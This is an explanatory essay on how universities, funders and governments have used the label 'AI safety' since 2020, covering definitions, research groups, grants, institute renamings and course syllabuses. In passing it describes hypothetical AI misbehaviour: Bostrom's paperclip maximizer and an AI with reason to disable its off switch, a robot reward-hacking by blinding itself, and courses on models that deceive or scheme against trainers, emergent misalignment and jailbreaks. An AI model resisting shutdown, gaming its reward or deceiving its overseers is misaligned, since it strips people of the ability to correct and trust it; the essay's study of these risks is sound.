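# What "AI safety" covers in universities, and how that has changed since 2020

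## What did "AI safety" mean before universities took it up?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, but researchers disagree about which harms the term covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, state the broad definition simply: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. This definition includes studies of racial bias in hiring software as well as studies of machines that escape human control. The narrow definition covers only research on preventing misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), deliberate misuse, loss of human control, and catastrophe from highly capable systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the broad definition in tension with how safety researchers and organizations tend to talk.

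Researchers from three traditions were using the name "AI safety" before university groups, courses and conferences began to take it up in about 2020. They had different ideas of harm, so the name had no settled meaning. Some researchers welcome a wider field. Others complain that the name has become too vague, which assumes that its meaning was once settled.

### Engineers, futurists and fairness researchers

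Safety engineering, the oldest of the three, deals with things like reactors, railways and cars. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the definition that dominates in industry: a system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The definition rules out only "unacceptable" risk because nobody can remove all risk, so each industry has to decide how much it will tolerate for a given use and setting. Standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for cars include this idea. Engineers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job. This practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Engineers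 were mostly concerned with direct physical harms, such as deaths, burns and broken bones, though severe psychological injury counted too.

Existential safety is work on the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a safe advanced AI, which Yudkowsky called "Friendly". The institute later turned to the dangers of such a system, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005,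 gave the best-known illustration of the danger, in which a superintelligent system with the trivial goal of making paperclips has reason to turn the whole planet into a factory. It also has reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the field attracted money and researchers, and more of the work became experimental.

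Much of this happened outside the usual academic channels. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* concludes that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building a separate community, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

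Fairness and accountability researchers studied how AI systems were already affecting people, for instance when hiring or lending software treated one group worse than another. They didn't need the word "safety" to describe this work. They ran their own workshops from 2014 and an annual conference, now called FAccT, from 2018. Ahmed and colleagues note that commentators often present this "AI ethics" community as directly opposed to the safety community.

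Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that many problems of fairness, accountability and transparency were not often considered AI safety problems because they pose no immediate and direct risk to anyone's body or property. This is the engineers' criterion, yet Fearnley and Habli class existential risk, the subject of *ARCHES*, as a later addition to what safety covered, along with systemic injustice. Extinction could be counted as harm to health on the largest possible scale, but they would answer that the category of existential risk also includes speculative long-term dangers and the loss of human agency, which lie beyond traditional concerns about physical harm. The original meaning of "AI safety" therefore depends on whose usage is taken as the original.

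### How the name spread

The origin of the phrase is uncertain. University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* credits the university's own computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) points to his 2011 publication on "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". An employer and an award notice are weak evidence that he coined the phrase, but the publication's title shows that the words were in use by 2011. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged scientists to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values even while improving themselves. This early work used engineering vocabulary to describe an existential worry.

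David Krueger, co-author of ARCHES and a long-time member of the existential-safety community, dates the community's adoption of the name "AI safety" to around 2015. According to Krueger, the community wanted to make its concern respectable, so it widened that concern to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is a paper from around 2016, which became the standard reference for what the name covered.

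*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had one objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It lists five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | Where the fault lies |
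|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster | The objective is wrong |
| Reward hacking | It disables its own vision, since its reward depends on seeing no mess | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | It bins a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can answer a question about every object | The objective is right but too expensive to check often |
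| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | The system does harm while learning |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It carries habits from an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The system learned from the wrong conditions |

The vase example shows what "concrete" meant. One obvious way to keep the robot from breaking the vase is to penalize it by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" also has to be defined, and if the robot is carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly may be far from passive.

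*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not include fairness in its list. It strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, but treated these as another class of problem. The distinction was hard to maintain. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei illustrated distributional shift with an incident that could equally serve as a textbook case for fairness research: Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He attributed the error to training photographs that mostly showed white people.

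The interview also supports Krueger's account of the paper's effect better than Krueger's account of its motive. Amodei said that the interest began with speech recognizers, which did very well on clean, unaccented recordings and terribly on accents or noise. The existing papers on such failures were scattered and often tied to particular applications. Amodei found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but preferred to stick to systems like those of the day, and wanted to fill a "middle space" between the two literatures. Amodei also mentioned a disagreement with "the AI safety community", meaning the people who worried about extreme scenarios, so in August 2016 the name could still refer to them in particular. None of this sounds like a plan to make extinction risk respectable by disguising it. Yet Amodei also held that Bostrom's scenarios were what these same problems would look like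 in a system more powerful than humans, and reported with some pleasure that Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic about long-term risk, had praised the paper. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) presented the paper as a way to ground a debate that had been "very hypothetical and speculative". So the meaning of "AI safety" did widen, and this did win over sceptics. The evidence that this was the intention is mainly Krueger's recollection, and both Krueger and Amodei are describing a history in which they took part.

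Some people treated wording as strategy. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, a forum essay from about 2017, urged the community to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk" so that policymakers and sceptics would listen. A commenter warned that if money came, computer science departments would rebrand their research as AI safety, as chemists had rebranded theirs as nanotechnology in the 2000s. The commenter also asked what a student should expect from a class on AI safety: "Robot mishaps or the alignment problem?"

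Engineers also complained about the term "AI safety". In November 2018, Ladkin wrote to a mailing list for safety specialists that it "may or may not have anything to do with safety as we conceive it" (*AI and safety*, Ladkin 2018). Ladkin cited an AI researcher's list of short-term safety risks, which included poisoned training data, models that nobody could interpret, and "undesirable model bias", a problem Amodei and colleagues had set aside two years earlier.

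### Narrower names

People whose main concern was extinction began to want their own term. The first to catch on was "alignment", the task of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. According to the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015, and it took off in 2018 with a popular newsletter and the launch of a website called the Alignment Forum. The person who started the thread thought people preferred "alignment" because it distinguished existential risk from the other ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to cover. If these dates are right, the term was not coined in response to the broadening of "AI safety", which began around 2015, but that broadening may have contributed to its popularity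 after 2018.

The meaning of "alignment" also shifted. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* prefers the word to "safety" but notes that it too is losing ground and may need replacing. One reason is that alignment describes a technical task, and companies do a version of it whenever they train a chatbot on people's preferences, without extinction in mind. Krueger describes a researcher who recently claimed to do "just" alignment and none of the crazy safety stuff. Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

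"Existential safety" refers to preventing a particular outcome, by whatever method. In 2020, Critch and Krueger devoted a section to distinguishing it from AI safety in general. They judged the AI systems of the time too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but thought solutions to present safety problems might carry over to stronger systems. Solutions that didn't could give people a false sense of security. They also thought fairness and accountability might become existential issues if AI gained much more power over the world. Krueger says people promoted the phrase "existential safety" specifically to fight the dilution of "AI safety". A contributor quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment* accepts "AGI existential safety" as the most popular term that is relatively unambiguous, at least until a better one appears.

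### Some terms, with a medical chatbot

Five kinds of work come up repeatedly in arguments over the label, and a chatbot that answers patients' questions can illustrate them all.

- **Robustness** research tries to keep the chatbot's behaviour acceptable when its inputs are unusual or hostile, for example when a patient misspells the name of a drug or an attacker hides instructions in a document.
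- **Fairness** research measures whether the chatbot serves some groups of patients worse than others, and tries to close the gap.
- **Personalization** adapts its answers to one patient's history, preferences and circumstances.
- **Interpretability** researchers examine the model's internal workings to find out why it produced a given answer.
- **Red-teaming** means attacking the chatbot on purpose, usually before release, to find the failures before patients or criminals do.

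### Telling a broader field from a diluted one

People who call the field broader, or diluted, are usually making several claims at once, and each needs to be checked separately. One claim is about whether the work itself has changed. If a laboratory now calls its work safety but hasn't taken up new questions or methods, it has only relabelled the work. Relabelling is hard for outsiders to detect under the broad definition, which depends on what researchers aim to do. A team could bring an unchanged experiment into the field by changing its reason for running it, or only the reason it gives in the paper's introduction.

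The amount of originally intended safety work can grow even as its share of the field falls. Suppose that 50 of 100 safety papers in one year deal with loss of control, and that some years later 200 of 1,000 do. The work has quadrupled, but its share has dropped from a half to a fifth. The growth would reassure someone who feared that nobody would do the research, though the smaller share would worry someone who fears that reviewers and funders will lose sight of it. The result also depends on which work is considered original, since an engineer and a member of the existential-safety community would count different papers.

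"Dilution" can mean that readers are less able to tell from the label "AI safety" what a paper is about, or that the amount or share of the original work has fallen. People who use the word do not always say which they mean.

If a group that has spent ten years making image classifiers cope with blurred photographs applies the same method to new photographs and puts "AI safety" in the paper's title, it has only relabelled its work. This doesn't reduce the amount of research on loss of control. That research's share of the field falls slightly if one counts every paper with the label, but stays the same if one counts only papers that meet the narrow definition. The title would mislead a student looking for work on loss of control, but would seem accurate to a railway engineer who needs cameras that can spot an obstacle in fog.

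## Which university groups took up the name, and what encouraged them?

Berkeley, Stanford and MIT each have a university group that works on AI safety, but only Stanford's uses the phrase in its name. Berkeley opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and a Berkeley graduate started MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group around 2021. Both groups began with the worry that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. Professors of software verification and aerospace engineering started the Stanford Center for AI Safety. They already used "safety" as an ordinary professional word, and their group was the furthest of the three from the existential-safety community.

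### Three beginnings

The Berkeley center's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center under Stuart Russell. The center's proposed topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and the inconsistency of human values. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, summed up the aim as teaching machines what a person really wants instead of having them rely on their initial programming.

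Open Philanthropy called this "AI safety", although the center's name did not include the phrase. It hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would draw researchers into the subject and establish it within mainstream machine learning. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. Russell already had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, but had committed most of it or soon would. According to Open Philanthropy, he would not have planned to announce a center without substantial new money. The grant therefore explains why the center opened when it did, but Russell was already interested in the problem and had been writing about value alignment since 2014. Open Philanthropy gave even odds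 that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group is an offshoot of Berkeley's group. In June 2021, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley under Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and was due to join the MIT faculty that summer (Filan, 2021). The MIT group describes its purpose as making AI "more safe and socially beneficial", with an emphasis on how people and AI systems interact. In 2022 the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences gave Hadfield-Menell an early-career fellowship and classified the work as "Alignment" (Schmidt Sciences, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*).

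Much of the research at the Stanford Center for AI Safety predated the center. An early, undated brochure from the center lists four professors and their research groups. Clark Barrett and David Dill worked on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Mykel Kochenderfer, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, had worked on airspace modelling and aircraft collision avoidance before joining Stanford in 2013. These researchers didn't need to take the word "safety" from people who worried about superintelligence. Kochenderfer still treats aviation as the example to follow. In an interview with Stanford HAI, he held up models of the Wright brothers' 1903 biplane and an early airliner to show how much aircraft had advanced through decades of incremental improvement and testing.

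The Stanford Center for AI Safety has since grown well beyond verification. Another undated brochure from the center also lists Emma Brunskill, whose interests include fairness, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The center's *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies, lists more than sixteen affiliated professors in seven departments, with a column explaining each one's "AI Safety Connection". Charles Eesley's is misinformation on digital platforms, Sanmi Koyejo's is fairness, robustness and privacy, and the psychiatrist Nina Vasan's is the effect of chatbots on mental health. Only the entry for Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, mentions catastrophic risk, which Luby considers alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

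This list comes close to the broad definition of AI safety. It is better evidence of how the center uses the label than of how its affiliates do, because professors can join a center without changing their research. Koyejo, for example, runs a separate laboratory called Stanford Trustworthy AI Research.

### A proof at Stanford and an off switch at MIT

The two traditions can be compared through the kind of result each one looks for. In verification, an engineer chooses a set *X* of situations and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, then tries to prove that a neural network *f* satisfies

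*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

Suppose that *f* advises pilots, *X* contains every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and *Y* contains only advice to turn away. A proof covers every situation in *X*, including those that a million tests would miss, and a failed proof may turn up a specific situation in which the advice is wrong. Dill helped develop Reluplex, an algorithm that attempts such proofs for deep neural networks. But an engineer has to define *X* and *Y*, and if they forget a kind of encounter, the aircraft may still crash even though the proof is valid.

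Hadfield-Menell's research starts from the suspicion that nobody can write such a specification for human values. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield-Menell calls a complete specification "unlikely, if not impossible" and warns that a system optimizing the wrong objective may cause "harm or catastrophe". The piece gives the example of an AI that, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, has a reason to disable its own off switch.

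*The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, examines how to remove a robot's reason to disable its off switch. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates it to November 2016. Let *U* be the value of some action to a person, and suppose the robot is unsure what *U* is. If the robot acts at once, the person's expected gain is E[*U*], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, the gain is zero. If it proposes the action and lets the person decide, a person who judges correctly will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so the expected gain is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative. For example, if *U* is equally likely to be 6 or −4, acting is worth 1 on average, switching off is worth 0 and asking is worth 3. A robot designed to maximize the person's gain therefore has a reason to leave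 the switch alone, as long as it remains uncertain and the person usually judges well.

A verification researcher could take this as a theory of where specifications should come from, and the two approaches complement each other in that way. The Stanford engineers start from a given requirement and have trouble proving that a large network meets it, while the Berkeley and MIT researchers find it hard to decide what the requirement should be.

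Both groups now publish on many other subjects too, as four of the 2025 papers listed in the MIT group's *Research* (Algorithmic Alignment Group) show. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* continues the work begun at Berkeley on machines that help a person whose goals they have to learn. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examines how companies' choices affect the misuse of video generators, a harm that is already happening. Another paper sets out open problems in managing the risks of models whose weights anyone can download, and *Randomness, Not Representation* argues that tests of a language model's "cultural alignment" are unreliable. Hadfield-Menell now describes the group's research as examining the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback and designing social structures to oversee those systems.

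The Stanford engineers have moved towards language models. Kochenderfer has a grant from a programme called AI Safety Science to build an automated framework for evaluating them, and the Schmidt Sciences page *Mykel Kochenderfer* presents his background in safety-critical systems as his qualification. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's prospectus lists "Foundation Model Safety", which includes alignment, as one of five research areas, but the center's public website has no separate heading for it and begins its list with formal methods and control. Researchers who started with aircraft or with misaligned AI are now studying the same kind of system, and both groups call some of that work safety.

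### Who publishes with whom

Three groups are too few to describe a whole field. Social science doctoral students at Columbia University tried to map the field in *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They linked authors who had written a paper together. To keep papers with dozens of authors from dominating the map, they gave each link a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the paper's number of authors, so a link from a two-author paper counts as 1 and a link from a seventeen-author paper as a quarter.

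More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Elite universities dominate the rankings by eigenvector centrality, which scores an institution highly if it works with other high-scoring institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three most prolific institutions but ranked much lower because they collaborated less with outsiders. The students concluded that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy.

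They also found that people who change employers connect much of the network. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career. Part of this result follows from the method. An author needs at least two papers in the collection to show two affiliations, and also to act as a bridge, since everyone on a single paper is already linked. A fairer test would compare authors who moved with authors who stayed but published just as often.

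The choice of papers matters more. The students wanted the collection to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They compiled it by hand, starting with landmark papers and then following social media, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and prominent researchers' publication lists. They checked it against four expert reading lists. One list came from the Berkeley center, and using it may have raised Berkeley's standing. Engineers who publish on verification or control probably appear less often than they would in a collection built around the broad definition.

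Commenters on the study raised similar doubts. One thought 200 papers was a small sample, given that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had alone contributed to about 185. The same commenter suggested that universities might look central only because such programmes use academics as mentors, and the students added that fellows may list their graduate schools as their affiliation. Another pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, far more than the curated canon contains. The students agreed that they should test a larger collection, but they had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort their picture of such a fragmented field. Their map is therefore good evidence about a recognized core of safety research, where universities do seem to matter, but weak evidence about everyone who uses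 the name.

### Grants and membership fees

The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) published its own definition of safety and paid mostly for engineering. It planned to spend $20 million over two years, in awards of up to $1.5 million, on systems with machine-learning components. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for reducing risks from advanced AI.

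NSF's definition of safety differed from both the narrow one and the broad one. It included robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events and reliability when people make mistakes. NSF also wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy, and research on securing systems against adversaries, which makes up much of robustness research. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold and provide evidence. They also had to begin their titles with "SLES", the programme's initials, so every funded project had "safe" in its name.

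NSF gave $10.9 million to eleven projects in the first round. Most were about robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward). Two were clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, was on its near-term and long-term safety, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, was on verifying its output. The second project was also meant to help prevent bias, which NSF had not listed among its notions of safety. None of the eleven summaries mentions extinction.

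Money that Open Philanthropy had set aside for the dangers of advanced AI thus went into a programme that mostly supported control engineers and roboticists. This followed from NSF's aim, reported by Federal News Network, of applying lessons from building bridges and airplanes to software. Many control engineers already called their work safety before the grants, but the programme rewarded them for connecting that older use of the word to machine learning.

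Stanford's center also raises money from companies, and its prospectus lists what they get in return. Membership costs $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year. At the top level, companies work with professors to define research projects on their "most pressing AI safety challenges" and get help with recruiting. Under the heading "Brand positioning", the center tells companies that being associated with its research signals to regulators, customers and the public that they are committed to responsible AI. Members who give extra money can ask for it to support a particular research area, but the program director decides how to allocate it and the center publishes the results. The center's listed sponsors include Ford, Siemens and IBM, as well as Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

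The prospectus shows that the label has commercial value and that the center knows it. Whether this influenced any professor's choice of research can only be inferred. It seems unlikely for the founders, because they worked on verification and aircraft before anyone was selling memberships. The label's commercial value more plausibly explains the breadth of the current list, since a center that can offer something relevant to a carmaker, a consultancy and a chatbot company has more potential members than one that works only on proofs.

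### Governments drop the word

In 2025, British and American officials began to remove "safety" from the names of their AI bodies. On 14 February, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but his department also said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, feared that a range of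 harms would go unaddressed.

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised the opposite objection. The advocacy group argued that security usually implies an attacker, so an institute devoted to it might neglect systems that malfunction by themselves. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane works. Ten days after the announcement, however, a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and called the renamed institute critical to dealing with them. Officially, then, the institute kept most of what the narrow definition covers and dropped a part that only the broad definition includes.

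The American change went further. In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, invited universities, companies and other organizations to join a consortium for its new AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) asked members for expertise in any of a long list of areas, including "AI Safety", "Trustworthy AI", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness". "Safety" was thus used both to name the institute and its consortium and to describe one speciality within them, listed separately from fairness.

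In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and said the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Some of the earlier work, which many researchers would call safety, continues under other names. One of the consortium's six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, and another with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. It is hard to judge how much the reorganization changed in practice because the agency had never published records of what the consortium did, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted.

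By October 2026, NIST had removed all four of those terms from the list of expertise it wanted. It had also removed red-teaming and "socio-technical methodologies" and added "security vulnerabilities". The two lists don't show when NIST removed the terms, but political pressure had reached the agency by April 2025. That month, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that a directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI was beginning to affect government scientists and their outside partners.

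In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The new term had the same legal definition as the old one, and existing grants were exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On its list, NIST now asks for experts in "Super Intelligence Governance". Other agencies have been less consistent. Giella found in December that half of the twelve science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names (2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

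An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that the British and American renamings affect research agendas as well as governance. That is plausible, but the best evidence of researchers changing their language under political pressure comes from other fields. Government Executive (2026) described American climate researchers who rewrote their proposals so that a study of how weather affects soybean disease became a study of the disease. Fairness researchers have had similar reasons to be careful. Times Higher Education's *Trump’s anti-DEI research witch-hunt ‘absurd’ and ‘immoral’* reports that in 2025 the National Science Foundation began checking its approved grants for terms such as "inequity" and "marginalized", and that flagged projects could lose their funding. A fairness researcher might well look for another name for the same work, but "AI safety" would have been an odd choice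 for anyone seeking NIST's approval, because NIST removed both "AI safety" and "AI Fairness" from the same list.

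## What do safety courses and fellowships teach students to call safety?

A common route into AI safety research starts with a campus reading group, continues through an introductory course and a fellowship under an experienced researcher, and ends in a doctorate or a job. The existential-safety community built most of this route, and its courses use something close to the narrow definition. University courses for credit tend to cover more topics, but still far fewer than the broad definition includes.

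### From a reading group to a research project

The best-known introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Under the 2022 edition of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, participants prepared for about two hours a week, then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator. The organizers founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run such courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first course that year had 400 participants, and it had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. That total includes people who took a biosecurity course, so the number who studied AI safety is smaller.

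Student groups run their own versions. By 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was offering them Ngo's curriculum, with an option to do all the reading during the weekly meeting. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by MIT's student group MAIA, still works this way, with no work outside its eight weekly meetings. Kairos, which funds and mentors the students who run such groups, supported 65 of them at 51 universities in fall 2025.

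Some groups teach policy. Brown's group, BAIST (2025), focuses on preventing catastrophic risks and hopes to prepare students for a career in AI safety. At Berkeley, BASIS adapted its policy fellowship from one at Harvard. The fellowship's first reading is a paper on the boundary between AI safety and AI security, the distinction that led Britain to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

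Ngo's course consisted mostly of reading and discussion. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, started a more technical alternative. In *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, the organizers say it has recorded lectures and homework on experimental machine learning, and overlaps little with Ngo's course. Catastrophe was still a large part of it. Students learned about AI weapons, models that deceive the people training them, and "value lock-in", in which AI permanently fixes one set of values in place. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later wrote a textbook whose title, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists ethics separately from safety.

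Among the fellowships, SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs newcomers with experts for part-time, remote projects. MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London, gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, free housing and a computing budget. Its fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. Fellows can apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page puts recent acceptance at roughly 80%.

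MATS has widened its range too. The unsigned analysis lists five research tracks for summer 2026, on subjects such as theory, experiments and governance. For winter 2027, MATS offered seven, including systems security and biosecurity. It has expanded towards other ways a catastrophe might happen rather than towards fairness or privacy.

### Courses for credit

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on AI safety in fall 2025. Harvard (2025) recorded 65 students on its official evaluation. MIT students could also apply, Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, applicants first had to reproduce a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

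The course syllabus *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) lists ten guest lecturers. Eight worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two worked at Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which specialize in safety. Barak warned students about the potential conflict of interest with OpenAI. Given these guests, the course probably teaches safety as AI companies practise it. Its lecture topics support this, since one lecture was on companies' content policies and another was on the documents that specify how a model should behave.

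Jay Chooi is one example of how the steps connect. Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group when the course began, according to a class blog post by Chooi, Siwek and Wang. For a final project, Chooi and three classmates studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) gives the example of a model that comes to like owls after training on lists of numbers.

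Stanford's introductory course, CS120, opens with the question "What Does Safe AI Mean Anyways?" Its fall 2025 schedule has seventeen regular sessions (Stanford, 2025). Two are mainly about attacks on models, one is about AI and mental health, and another is about social-choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. One session covers both governance and evaluation. No session has existential risk in its title, though one covers scalable oversight of advanced AI.

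The Stanford course description mentions fairness, but none of the session titles do. Students may well have encountered fairness in a lecture on the effects of training data, or from a guest, Deb Raji of Berkeley, who is known for auditing AI systems for bias. The year before, Stanford (2024) scheduled a guest lecture on "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics" and a whole session on technical governance. New subjects in 2025 included mental health and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).

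Other universities use the words differently. UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) is called "AI Alignment" and teaches methods of learning from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback, for "both safety and practicality". *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* begins with control theory, much as the Stanford engineers did. Princeton's *COS 598A* includes accountability and "sociotechnical AI safety", which comes closest to AI ethics research. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025), a five-day course at Oxford, also included sociotechnical questions.

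### Three syllabuses, week by week

The table compares the 2022 edition of AGI Safety Fundamentals, Barak's fall 2025 course and the late-2026 edition of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. Each week appears under its main subject, and the table omits the optional introduction and the final project period of the 2022 course. BlueDot's course has six units, and part-time students take one a week.

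| Main subject | AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | Harvard, 2025 | BlueDot Impact, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Alignment training | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | ⅓ | 1 | 0 |
| Effects on users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing and defences | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | ⅔ | 5 | 2 |
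| **Total** | **7** | **13** | **6** |

Some of these weeks and units could be classified differently. The two Harvard weeks under existential risk cover recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and models that scheme or deceive. A reader who considers deception an everyday fault would count only the first. Harvard's week on model specifications is under alignment training because a specification describes what the training should achieve, but it could also count as governance. BlueDot's opening unit, "The technical challenge with AI", is under "Other" and may well include some existential risk. Its unit on defences could count partly as robustness. None of these changes would give fairness or privacy a week of its own in any of the three courses.

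In the first three weeks of the 2022 course, students read arguments for why AI might become generally intelligent, why it might acquire goals nobody intended, and how that could end in catastrophe. They then studied remedies, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone. Only a few readings covered robustness, including one on using one language model to find another's failures.

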